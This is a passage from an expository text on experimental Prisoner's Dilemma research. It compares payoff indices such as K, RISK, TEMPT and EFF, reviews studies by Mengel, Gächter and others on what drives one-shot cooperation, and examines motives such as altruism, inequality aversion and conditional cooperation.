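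*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) instead divides each gap by a payoff. Its indices are RISK = (P − S)/P, TEMPT = (T − R)/T, and EFF (efficiency) = (R − P)/R. In a 2015 working paper, Mengel described risk as the percentage loss from cooperating alone and temptation as the percentage gain from defecting alone. The description of temptation is slightly loose. When Anna's earnings go from $3 to $5, they rise by 67 percent, but TEMPT is only 0.4, the share of the $5 she gives up by cooperating.

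The table gives all eight indices for Anna and Ben's game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and for each player's payoffs in Dresher's matrix. It also gives the indices for Anna and Ben's game with $5 added to every payoff.

| Index | Formula | Anna and Ben | Anna and Ben, plus $5 | Alchian (Row) | Williams (Column) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (R − P)/(T − S) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Greed | (T − R)/(T − S) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
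| Fear | (P − S)/(T − S) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| g | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| l | (P − S)/(R − P) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| RISK | (P − S)/P | 1 | 0.17 | undefined | 3 |
| TEMPT | (T − R)/T | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| EFF | (R − P)/R | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |

Expressing Anna's payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every number by 100 and leaves all eight indices unchanged. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't alter the gaps between payoffs, so K, greed, fear, g and l, which divide one gap by another, stay the same. RISK, TEMPT and EFF change because they divide a gap by a payoff. Adding $5 to every payoff, for example, lowers Anna's RISK from 1 to 0.17, although cooperating with a defector still costs her one dollar.

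In Dresher's matrix, RISK is undefined for Alchian because his P is zero. If RAND had paid both men an extra penny per round, RISK would have been 1 for each of them. With two extra pennies, it would have been 0.5 for Alchian and 0.6 for Williams. In Tucker's version, EFF is undefined because the prisoners get R = 0 if neither confesses.

Experimenters face this issue whenever they pay people for turning up, as Dal Bó did with his $5. Whether that money counts as part of the payoffs depends on how participants think. Someone who thinks about the total she will take home may care less about losing a dollar if she is sure of getting five, while someone who thinks only about the game will ignore the fee. Gächter and colleagues note that this doesn't matter when comparing games within one group of participants who all get the same fee. Comparisons between studies with different fees may need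 g, l or K.

A different weakness of K is that it treats greed and fear as interchangeable. Suppose R is 8 and P is 4. If T is 12 and S is 2, greed is 0.4 and fear is 0.2. If T is 10 and S is 0, greed is 0.2 and fear is 0.4. K is 0.4 in both games. If people respond more strongly to one than to the other, cooperation will differ between these games and K won't predict the difference. Gächter and colleagues report that several researchers have found different cooperation rates at the same K, and cite as an example a 2018 paper by Moisan and colleagues, *Not all prisoner's dilemma games are equal*.

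### Changing one payoff at a time

Changing a single payoff can more than double the cooperation rate. In 2016, Charness and colleagues ran one-shot games in which T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1, while R was 3, 4, 5 or 6. *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022) reports that the cooperation rate in these games rose from about 23 percent when R was 3 to 60 percent when R was 6.

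It is harder to say why people cooperated more as R rose, because raising R changes two incentives at once. When R goes from 3 to 6, the gain from mutual cooperation rises from 1 to 4, and the extra profit from defecting against a cooperator falls from 4 to 1. Either change, or both, may have increased cooperation. R also affects which pair earns more in total. Because T + S is 8, two cooperators earn more than a defector and a cooperator only when R is 5 or 6. The totals are equal when R is 4, and the cooperators earn less when R is 3.

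Schneider and Shields used the same values of T, P and S, and they also found that cooperation rose as the payoff to both players for mutual cooperation increased from 3 to 4 to 6. They then tried a game in which mutual cooperation paid one player 4 and the other 6. The better-paid players cooperated only 36 percent of the time, compared with 34.7 percent when both got 4, although their own K had doubled from 0.33 to 0.67. The players who got 4 cooperated significantly less than when their partners also got 4, even though their own payoffs were the same. An index that uses only one player's payoffs can therefore mislead in an asymmetric game such as Dresher's.

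Changing P alone causes a similar difficulty. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016), whose work Gächter and colleagues review, had each participant play 11 games that differed only in P, and people cooperated less as P rose. But raising P both shrinks the gain from mutual cooperation and increases the loss from cooperating with a defector, so either effect could explain the drop in cooperation.

In 2001, two overlapping groups of researchers each published an experiment that tried to separate the effects of greed and fear. Schmidt and colleagues varied R and P across six games while keeping T and S fixed, and found that greed and fear had effects of similar size. But with T and S fixed, raising greed or fear reduces the gain from mutual cooperation unless the other falls by the same amount. Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping R and P fixed and using high and low values of T and S.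 They found that greed reduced cooperation more than fear did, the opposite of what Rapoport and Chammah had concluded.

Participants in both experiments changed partners but learned the result of each game before playing the next. What happened in earlier games affected their later choices. The same was true in a 2006 experiment by Vlaev and Chater, who found more cooperation at higher values of K.

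People may also differ in which payoffs discourage them from cooperating. Au and colleagues (2012) and Ng and Au (2016) studied the uncertainty of each move, since cooperating earns either R or S and defecting earns either T or P. They defined a game's riskiness as R − S divided by the sum of R − S and T − P, so cooperating is riskier when its two possible payoffs are far apart compared with those of defecting. People who dislike risk cooperated more in the less risky games, and people who seek risk cooperated more in the riskier ones. Gächter and colleagues object that this measure also rises when T falls or R rises, so the risk seekers may have responded to a smaller temptation or a larger joint gain rather than to the risk.

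### Seventy-three games from other people's experiments

Mengel compared experiments with different payoffs, drawing on 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants, to see which features of the matrix go with high cooperation. She found that RISK best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and that TEMPT best explained differences between finitely repeated ones.

For one-shot play, a regression on her 73 games estimated how the cooperation rate varies with each index when the other two stay the same. The rate was about 2.6 percentage points lower when RISK was 0.1 higher, and about 2.9 points higher when EFF was 0.1 higher. TEMPT made practically no difference.

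Many of these games are not Prisoner's Dilemmas in the strict sense, so Gächter and colleagues reran the regression without the games that failed the standard conditions. With the 66 games that satisfy T > R > P > S, the estimated effect of RISK fell from 2.6 points to 1.4. With the 36 that also satisfy 2R > T + S, it fell to about half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of EFF stayed at about 3 points throughout, though the evidence for it was only marginal in the smallest sample.

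Gächter and colleagues suggest that S explains why RISK matters more in the games that fail the condition 2R > T + S. When T + S is larger than 2R, the pair earns most if one person cooperates and the other defects. Raising S lowers RISK, but it also raises the pair's total from this outcome, so someone who cares about the total may cooperate more for a reason unrelated to risk.

The reanalysis weakens Mengel's conclusion without refuting it. Thirty-six games aren't many, and the estimate for them is imprecise. The effect of a 0.1 rise in RISK could plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point drop in cooperation to a 2-point increase, a range that still includes Mengel's original figure. The games also came from experiments with different instructions and procedures, and their designers chose the payoffs for their own reasons. If researchers who chose high-risk matrices also tended to write instructions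 that discouraged cooperation, the regression would attribute the effect of the instructions to the matrix.

Arigapudi and colleagues accept the finding about risk and offer an explanation. They use 29 of Mengel's laboratory sessions, from 16 papers, in which people played one-shot games and cooperated 37 percent of the time on average. In these sessions, cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on g. Most theories have trouble explaining why g had no effect, because a higher g makes defecting more profitable and should reduce cooperation.

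Their explanation assumes that people learn by trying things out. Suppose nearly everyone defects, and Anna cooperates twice and defects twice, each time with a new partner, then adopts whichever move earned more on average. In the normalised payoffs, defecting will probably earn her 0 both times. If she happens to meet one cooperator while trying cooperation, she earns 1 with that partner and loses l with the other, so cooperation looks better if l is less than 1. The value of g affects her earnings only if she meets a cooperator while trying defection, and she would then usually conclude that defecting is better anyway. The theory predicts a cooperation rate of between 24 and 33 percent when l is below a threshold, and universal defection when l is above it. The threshold is 1 for two trials of each move and 0.5 for three.

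This can only apply to people who have had a chance to learn, as in sessions where participants play many strangers and see the results, and not to someone who plays once. Even with learning, fear doesn't always matter more than greed. Ahn and colleagues gave feedback after every game and found that greed mattered more.

### Eight games with the same reward

Gächter and colleagues designed their experiments to change one of Mengel's indices at a time. In an early attempt, 62 Nottingham students played 15 games and learned the results only at the end. In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021) report choosing payoffs that covered almost every value the indices can take when no payoff is negative and both standard conditions hold. K ranged from 0.02 to 0.88. In one of the games, with payoffs of 12, 10.8, 4.8 and 4.6, a player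 facing a defector earned only 0.2 less by cooperating than by defecting, and 65 percent of the students cooperated.

Cooperation across the 15 games ranged from 37 to 77 percent. A rise of 0.1 in EFF was associated with a 4-point rise in cooperation, while RISK and TEMPT had no statistically significant effect. But the games rarely differed in just one index, so it was hard to isolate each index's effect.

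The main experiments used eight games, one for every combination of a low or high value of each of the three indices. RISK was 0.55 or 0.90, TEMPT was 0.17 or 0.38, and EFF was 0.20 or 0.60. R was always 500 points. All eight games satisfy both standard conditions.

Three groups played the eight games. The 162 Nottingham students and 160 Mechanical Turk workers each played all eight (a within-subject design), and the other 1,609 workers each played one chosen at random (a between-subject design). The last three columns of the table give the cooperation rates in percent.

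| T | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | K | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
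| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Each index takes its low value in four games and its high value in the other four, so a simple way to see its effect is to compare the average cooperation rates of the two groups. The changes, in percentage points, are below.

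| Change | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Raising RISK had little effect on cooperation in any group, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This result is more persuasive than the reanalysis of Mengel's data because the sample of workers who played one game was large enough to rule out all but modest effects. Based on the standard error, raising RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 is unlikely to have lowered their cooperation rate by more than about 5 percentage points.

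EFF is the only index that, when raised, increased cooperation in all three groups, so Gächter and colleagues call its effect robust. The average effect is well supported, but a larger gain from cooperation may do little for some people when T is also high. Among workers who played one game, raising EFF increased cooperation by 14 points in both comparisons where TEMPT was low, but the increases were 3 points and zero where TEMPT was high. Workers who played all eight games showed much the same pattern, but among students the increase was between 8 and 12 points in every comparison.

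Another objection is that other features of the game change along with EFF. RISK is 0.55 in both the first and fifth rows of the larger table, but only because S rises along with P. In points, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 110 in the first game and 220 in the fifth. The fifth game is also worse by both g and l, which rise from 0.33 to 1 and from 0.37 to 2.2, respectively. Perhaps people were reacting to the larger loss.

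Other rows of the table make that unlikely. When P is 400 and T is 600, lowering S from 180 to 40 increases the loss from 220 points to 360, but the cooperation rate changes by only 5 percentage points among students. Among workers it changes by 2 or 3, rising in one experiment and falling in the other. Gächter and colleagues analysed g and l separately in the high-EFF and low-EFF games. They found no significant effect of l in either set until they accounted for participants' expectations, and then only a weak one among students in the low-EFF games. A higher g reduced cooperation among students in both sets, and in the high-EFF set it also reduced cooperation among workers who played all eight games.

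### Why temptation mattered only to people who saw several games

The most surprising result is that TEMPT was the strongest influence on people who played all eight games but made no difference to people who played only one. Sample size doesn't explain this. Gächter and colleagues aimed for 200 people per game in the one-game experiment, partly because they had already seen a large effect of TEMPT. The largest drop in cooperation reasonably consistent with the one-game result is about 5 points, half the drop among workers who played all eight games.

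They suggest that contrast explains the difference. Someone who has just seen a game in which defecting against a cooperator pays 600 will notice when the next game pays 800, whereas someone who sees only the 800 has nothing to compare it with. Alternatively, people who see the numbers change from game to game may assume that the experimenter wants their choices to change too. Either explanation would make the effect of TEMPT partly a product of the experiment's design.

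The finding changed Gächter and colleagues' conclusions. In the 2021 version of their paper, before they had run the one-game experiment, they emphasised that temptation reduces cooperation and has a larger effect than risk. By 2024 they had shifted their emphasis to the gain from mutual cooperation.

The difference between the within-subject and between-subject results also affects how to compare published cooperation rates, because most participants in most experiments see only one matrix. If one laboratory uses a higher T than another, the within-subject results suggest that its cooperation rate should be noticeably lower, but the between-subject results suggest that it may not be. No students played only one game, because Nottingham couldn't recruit enough of them. So we don't know whether temptation would also stop mattering to students, who are the usual participants in these experiments.

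Dropout is another limitation. In the eight-game experiment, 39 workers (24 percent of those who started) left before the end, compared with three students. Workers who were more patient or needed the money more may have been more likely to stay.

Individual choices were also less consistent than the averages. A consistent person who cooperates when RISK is high should also cooperate when RISK is low and nothing else has changed. Gächter and colleagues checked twelve such pairs of games, four for each index. Depending on the index, 30 to 37 percent of students and 32 to 43 percent of workers were inconsistent at least once. Workers were most inconsistent for RISK, which may have made any real effect of RISK harder to detect in that group.

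### How well does K predict cooperation?

Researchers who want to adjust for payoffs usually need a single number, and K is the most common choice. Gächter and colleagues plotted the 24 cooperation rates from their three groups against K and found that cooperation rose by an average of 3 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in K. By that estimate, the cooperation rate should be about 14 percentage points higher in the game with the highest K of their eight (0.59) than in the game with the lowest (0.13).

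They conclude that K predicts cooperation well. That seems generous, since K accounted for only 26 percent of the variation in the 24 rates. It worked best for the students, whose cooperation rates put the games in almost the same order as K did. The correlation was weaker for both groups of workers and, with only eight games in each, not statistically significant.

Much of the remaining variation came from who played and how many games they played. In the harshest game, the three groups' cooperation rates differed by up to 25 points, more than the 14-point effect of moving from the harshest game to the gentlest. Adjusting for K can therefore remove some of the difference between two studies, but it doesn't make their participants or procedures comparable.

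### What people expected the other player to do

Gächter and colleagues also asked participants how likely they thought the other player was to choose option A, from 0 to 100 percent. Since one of the two options was always cooperation, the answers show how much cooperation people expected. The researchers didn't pay for accurate answers, because a participant who earned money from both a choice and a guess could use one to insure against the other.

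People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate. Students who thought the other player was 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate were about 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves, and the figure was similar for workers who played one game. Money alone can't explain this, because defecting always pays more, and in three of the eight games its advantage is larger against a cooperator than against a defector. The pattern fits conditional cooperation, in which people cooperate if they expect the other player to.

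Payoffs may therefore work partly by changing expectations. If Anna sees that mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection, she may think Ben is more likely to cooperate, and so cooperate herself. To estimate this indirect effect, Gächter and colleagues multiplied the effect of an index on expectations by the effect of expectations on choices. Expectations accounted for 37 percent of the total effect of EFF among students, 23 percent among workers who played eight games, and 15 percent among those who played one. For TEMPT, the shares were 21 percent among students and 15 percent among workers who played eight games.

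These percentages depend on the assumption that nothing else influences both expectations and choices, which is doubtful. Participants answered both questions on the same screen. Someone who had already decided to defect might have reported a low expectation to justify the decision, and a generous person might assume that others are generous too.

Some of the expectations also had little to do with the payoffs. Most workers who played a single game seem to have expected the other player to choose whichever option was labelled A. The experimenters assigned the labels at random, so the expectation couldn't favour cooperation overall, but it suggests that many people new to the game were guessing.

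Expectations may also explain why RISK had so little effect. S matters only if the other player defects. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people who expect defection mostly want to defect anyway, so making S a little worse doesn't give them a reason to change their choice. People who expect cooperation don't expect to receive S.

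## What does a choice to cooperate reveal about a person?

In the one-shot games described in the previous section, between about a quarter and three quarters of people cooperated, although each of them would have earned more by defecting. They either made a mistake or wanted something besides their own earnings. The cooperation rate alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters because people who cooperate for different reasons will react differently to a new matrix or a new partner.

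### Payoffs in money and payoffs in utility

Game theorists and experimenters usually mean different things by a payoff. In the theory, payoffs are utilities, numbers that describe how much a player wants each outcome once she has taken everything into account. Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the example of a prisoner who goes free by confessing while the other man, who stayed silent, gets 20 years. If the first man would feel guilty, or if the other man's friends would come after him, going free is worth less to him than it seems. It may be worth less to him than both staying silent, in which case he isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

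If the numbers in the matrix already include guilt, fear and kindness, a player has no reason left to cooperate. The economist Ken Binmore therefore considers the analysis of the game "trivial". In *Why all the fuss* (2015), he defends the standard conclusion and calls the attempts to refute it fallacious. His argument uses revealed preference, the idea that people's choices determine the utilities an economist assigns to them. Lehtinen (2011) quotes this argument at length in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*.

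To fill in Anna's matrix, Binmore would first ask what she would do if she knew that Ben had cooperated. If she would defect, he writes a larger number for defecting alone than for mutual cooperation. He then asks what she would do if she knew that Ben had defected. If she would defect again, he writes a larger number for mutual defection than for cooperating alone. The numbers record that Anna defects whether she knows Ben cooperated or knows he defected, so to be consistent she must also defect when she doesn't know what he did. If she cooperates, the numbers were wrong and she was playing a different game.

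Lehtinen agrees that a rational player defects in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, but denies that this follows from the definition of a payoff. Anna never chooses between two certain outcomes during the game, because the outcome also depends on Ben's move. If she knew his move, she would be playing a different game. And if hypothetical choices count, one could also ask Anna to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she would pick mutual cooperation. Lehtinen thinks a person could cooperate even in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, though it would be irrational.

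Experimenters don't have to settle this dispute, since they control only the money. A participant who cooperates may want something besides the money, or she may have failed to choose what she wants. Lehtinen similarly argues that researchers running bargaining experiments can infer people's preferences from their choices if they assume that people play as the theory predicts, but they can't use the same choices to test the theory.

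Binmore also doubts that cooperation reveals a lasting concern for other people. In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, Binmore suggests that inexperienced participants may unconsciously follow a social norm that suits repeated dealings. They cooperate less as they gain experience, so a utility function fitted to their first choices will predict their later ones badly. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is just as psychological an explanation as a concern for others. The decline with experience fits both explanations, because someone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators will also stop after meeting enough defectors.

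### The given matrix and the effective matrix

In their 1978 book *Interpersonal Relations*, the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished a "given matrix" from an "effective matrix." The given matrix contains the payoffs that the situation offers each person, such as the experimenter's money. The effective matrix contains the payoffs after each person has adjusted them for other concerns, including what happens to the partner. People act on the effective matrix, which the experimenter does not see.

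Suppose Anna values her own money plus some fraction, a, of Ben's. If a is 0 she is selfish, and if a is 1 she cares about his money as much as her own. The table shows how much she values each outcome in two games from the previous section when a is 0.5. In the first game T, R, P and S are 600, 500, 200 and 90, and in the second they are 800, 500, 400 and 180.

| Outcome | First game: Anna's money | First game: value to Anna | Second game: Anna's money | Second game: value to Anna |
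|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 500 | 750 | 500 | 750 |
| Only Anna defects | 600 | 645 | 800 | 890 |
| Only Anna cooperates | 90 | 390 | 180 | 580 |
| Both defect | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |

Anna's concern for Ben is the same in both games. In the first she prefers to cooperate whatever he does, since 750 is more than 645 and 390 is more than 300, but in the second she prefers to defect whatever he does.

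In general, Anna cooperates if a is at least the cost to her divided by the benefit to Ben. When Ben cooperates, cooperating costs her T − R and gives him an extra R − S, so she cooperates if a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). When Ben defects, it costs her P − S and gives him an extra T − P, so she cooperates if a ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). In the first game the thresholds are 0.24 against a cooperator and 0.28 against a defector. In the second they are 0.94 and 0.55.

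If people were altruists of this kind, the cooperation rate would be the share of people whose concern for others exceeds a threshold set by the payoff matrix. The Nottingham students' rate fell from 49 percent in the first game to 28 percent in the second, but their concern for others needn't have changed.

Altruism can also lead a player to cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. In Anna and Ben's original game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Anna's threshold for cooperating is 0.67 if Ben cooperates but only 0.25 if he defects. This is because her cooperation gives him $3 at a cost to her of $2 if he cooperates, but $4 at a cost of $1 if he defects. With a at 0.5, she would therefore cooperate if he defected and defect if he cooperated. If she were unsure of his move, she would cooperate only if she thought his chance of cooperating was below two thirds.

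Defection does not prove that someone is selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can end up in the dilemma whatever their goals. If two participants had each promised their winnings to a different charity and cared only about that charity, they would face the same problem as two selfish participants.

### When the choice depends on what one expects

Other people care less about their partner's earnings than about the difference between those earnings and their own. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this in 1999. In their model, a person's utility is her own money, minus α times any amount by which she is behind, minus β times any amount by which she is ahead. Neither α nor β is negative, and α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

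If α and β are both 0.6 in Anna and Ben's original game, the equal outcomes are still worth 3 and 1. If Anna alone defects, she gets $5 but is $5 ahead of Ben, so the outcome is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her. If she alone cooperates, she gets nothing and is $5 behind, so the outcome is worth −3.

| Value to Anna | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3 | −3 |
| **Anna defects** | 2 | 1 |

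Anna now wants to do whatever Ben does. Cooperating gains her 1 if he cooperates and loses her 4 if he defects, so she will cooperate only if she is at least 80 percent sure that he will. In the two games in the earlier table, the same Anna would need to be about 67 percent sure in the first and 89 percent in the second.

She will cooperate with a known cooperator if β is at least (T − R)/(T − S), the greed index from the previous section. She will never cooperate with a known defector, because doing so would cost her money and leave her with less than the other player.

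Two people can therefore defect for quite different reasons, although their choices look the same in the data. A selfish player defects out of greed, and would do so even if she knew that Ben had cooperated. An inequality-averse player who is only 70 percent sure that Ben will cooperate defects out of fear. Mutual cooperation is her favorite outcome, and she would cooperate if she were guaranteed that Ben would too.

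Hartman, in a thesis on the game, counts at least five motives for defecting. Someone who wants to beat her partner, for example, would have a negative value of a in the altruism formula and would defect even when T was no larger than R. In 1950, Alchian defected for a different reason, to even up the winnings.

### Letting one player see the other's move

The most direct way to separate greed from fear is to have the players move in turn. In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover sees the first mover's choice before making their own. A second mover who defects after seeing cooperation can't be afraid of exploitation, because the first mover has no move left.

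Experimenters often combine this game with the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Each participant says in advance what she would do if the first mover cooperated and what she would do if the first mover defected, and the computer carries out the answer that applies. These are almost exactly the two questions that Binmore wanted to ask Anna, but here the answers affect how much real money participants receive. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness tested in 2000 whether people answer such hypothetical questions differently from how they react to an actual betrayal. They found no significant difference in conditional cooperation, though researchers have found differences in other kinds of games.

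In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) compared how the first mover's choice, the payoffs, repetition, gender, and country (Britain or the United States) affected cooperation. The first mover's choice had the largest effect. Clark and Sefton took this as evidence that people cooperate to return a favor, not out of unconditional altruism.

*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 96 students in Zürich. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5 points, and ten points were worth three Swiss francs. Every student chose a move as first mover and a response to each possible first move as second mover. They also estimated how likely second movers were to cooperate after each first move, and accurate estimates earned extra money. A die roll then assigned the roles.

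| Plan as second mover | Students | Cooperated as first mover | Expected cooperation after cooperating | Expected cooperation after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 45 | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| Match the first mover | 36 | 92% | 67% | 12% |
| Always cooperate | 9 | 78% | 61% | 19% |
| Do the opposite | 6 | 17% | 27% | 39% |

The simple altruism model fails badly here. With these payoffs, a second mover needs an a of at least 0.8 to cooperate after cooperation but only 0.125 to cooperate after defection. Under the model, anyone who cooperates after cooperation would also cooperate after defection, so no altruist would match the first mover's choice in both cases, and many would do the opposite, defecting after cooperation and cooperating after defection. But 36 students matched the first mover and six did the opposite. Overall, 47 percent cooperated after cooperation and 16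 percent after defection.

Inequality aversion can explain the 36 if their β is at least 4/9, but not the 15 students who cooperated after defection.

The first movers' choices are much harder to interpret. Given how often second movers cooperated, a first mover would earn an average of 16.7 points by cooperating and 16.3 by defecting. A perfectly selfish student with accurate expectations would therefore cooperate. Of the 45 students who always defected as second movers, 13 cooperated as first movers, and some of them may have been making this calculation. Such strategic reasons for cooperating become far more important when people play repeatedly.

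The groups also differed in their expectations, which is easy to mistake for a difference in motives. The students who always defected thought that only 35 percent of second movers would reward cooperation. Given their average beliefs, cooperating first would earn 13.8 points and defecting 18.4. The students who matched expected 67 percent to reward it, and given their average beliefs, cooperating would earn 21.8 points and defecting 14.8. Even a selfish person who shared the second group's beliefs would have cooperated. Each group seems to have expected other people to resemble itself, which psychologists call the consensus effect. This effect may also explain the link between expectations and choices that Gächter and colleagues found.

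The students who matched cooperated first about three times as often as those who always defected. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the direction of this difference when the calculation uses the students' own beliefs. If everyone had correct beliefs, the model would instead predict that inequality-averse people are less willing than selfish people to cooperate first, since they would suffer more from exploitation.

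### Which motive fits best?

Miettinen and colleagues compared six models of what the students wanted, counting how many students' choices each could explain given the students' stated beliefs. Pure selfishness explained 28 percent, altruism 44 percent and inequality aversion 60 percent. The other three models each explained 82 or 83 percent. In one, people care more about their partner's earnings when they are ahead than when they are behind. Another adds that people care less about a partner who has behaved badly.

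In the last of the three models, people put some weight on what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Binmore attributes this reasoning to his mother, who used to ask "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", and to Kant, and he thinks both were wrong. The reasoning may be logically flawed, but a model of motives only has to describe how people choose, and this one did so as well as any other model with a single adjustable number.

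These percentages make every model except selfishness look better than it is, because Miettinen and colleagues divided the students into eight groups by their choices and gave each group the weights that fitted it best. The selfishness model has no weights to adjust. When they also compared the models with a penalty for flexibility, the two models of conditional concern for the partner usually ranked near the top, though Kantian reasoning or inequality aversion beat them in some comparisons. Data from 96 people and a single matrix are probably not enough to show which model is best.

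Experiments that vary the matrix test the models more rigorously. Schneider and Shields designed the unequal rewards described in the previous section to learn whether people cooperate to raise the pair's total, to help whoever is worse off, or to keep the outcome equal. When both players get the same reward from mutual cooperation, all three motives favor it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays Anna 4, and Ben's reward rises from 4 to 6. Anna should cooperate more if she cares about the total and less if she dislikes inequality. If she cares about the worse-off player, her cooperation should not change, because the lower payoff is still 4.

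People in Anna's position did cooperate less, so Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality aversion fits best, at least when both players choose at once. But the same students also played the games in sequence, with the strategy method, and those results complicate the conclusion. The table shows cooperation rates in percent, with the first two rows from one group of 75 students and the last two from another group of 75.

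| Own reward, partner's reward | Both choose at once | Partner has already cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 37 | 37 |
| 4, 6 | 24 | 35 |
| 6, 6 | 51 | 57 |
| 6, 4 | 36 | 57 |

When students knew that the partner had cooperated, unequal rewards made almost no difference to their own cooperation. A person who simply dislikes unequal outcomes should mind them most when she is sure of getting one. Unequal rewards seem more likely to have made the students less confident in their partners. The better-paid students expected 60 percent of their partners to cooperate when both would get 6, and 52 percent when the partner would get only 4. But the worse-paid students' expectations fell by just 3 points, which seems too little to explain a 13-point drop in cooperation. And when Schneider and Shields multiplied all the payoffs by five, the drop in cooperation in the worse-paid group shrank to 3 points.

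The difference between the two columns is evidence of fear. In the last row, more than a third of the students who would cooperate with a known cooperator seem to have defected when they weren't sure what their partner would do. When the partner had already defected, no more than 8 percent cooperated in any of the games.

Another way to remove fear is to give the other player no move. At the end of the session, the students made 15 decisions about dividing money with someone who had no say. Those who were more generous also cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.49. Generosity measured this way therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between people in how often they cooperated, leaving much to be explained by beliefs, reciprocity and chance.

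### One person, several motives

The groups in the Zürich experiment may not be types of people. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a person who matches the first mover in one game also does so in others. The participants, 138 Mechanical Turk workers and 152 Nottingham students, played sequential versions of the eight games from the previous section.

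Depending on the game, between 27 and 48 percent of the workers chose to match the first mover, and the range for the students was almost the same. Between 40 and 59 percent chose to always defect. In both groups, more than 70 percent changed their plan at least once. Baader and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't carry a label such as "conditional cooperator" or "free-rider" over from one game to another with different payoffs.

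People were more likely to match a first mover's cooperation when defecting would gain them less, and when it would make the first mover lose more. This gain and loss are the two quantities in the altruism threshold, (T − R)/(R − S). Clark and Sefton had similarly found that doubling T significantly reduced conditional cooperation.

A selfish person who sometimes errs could produce the same pattern. She would cooperate by mistake more often when doing so reduced her payoff less, so a smaller T − R would lead her to return cooperation more often. A lower S hurts the betrayed first mover, but it also increases what a second mover loses by cooperating with a defector. She would make that mistake less often, and so would more often appear to be matching the first mover's choice.

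Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which each student made choices in 64 games in a single role. That was enough to estimate how erratic each student's choices were and how much weight the student gave to the partner's money. Of the second movers, 12 percent always took the most money after the first mover cooperated, and 6 percent always returned the cooperation. Most of the others cooperated in some games but not in others, depending largely on the payoffs. For 66 percent of all second movers, the estimated weight on the partner's money was significantly above zero.

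This is good evidence that many people who cooperate care about the other player. It is also evidence against treating reciprocity as a principle people follow no matter how much they must give up, since only 6 percent did so. Most had a limit, and a one-shot experiment with a single matrix shows only whether that limit was above or below the amount that matrix required them to give up.

### How often do both players face a dilemma?

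If people value the same money differently, some of them will not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma even when the experimenter's matrix is one. In the evolutionary biology paper *Individual variation evades the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Johnson, Stopka and Bell (2002) used a simulation to estimate how often this might happen. They took a standard matrix, added a separate random number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to each of the four payoffs, and checked whether the result still satisfied T > R > P > S.

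For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, about 63 percent of the altered matrices passed, but both players had a valid matrix in only 40 percent of pairs. The rates were lower when the payoffs were closer together. With payoffs half a point apart, 16 percent of matrices and 3 percent of pairs passed.

The exact figures depend on the amount of noise, which Johnson and colleagues chose for illustration. Independent noise is also a poor model of human motives, because someone who cares about her partner will value T less and S more at the same time.

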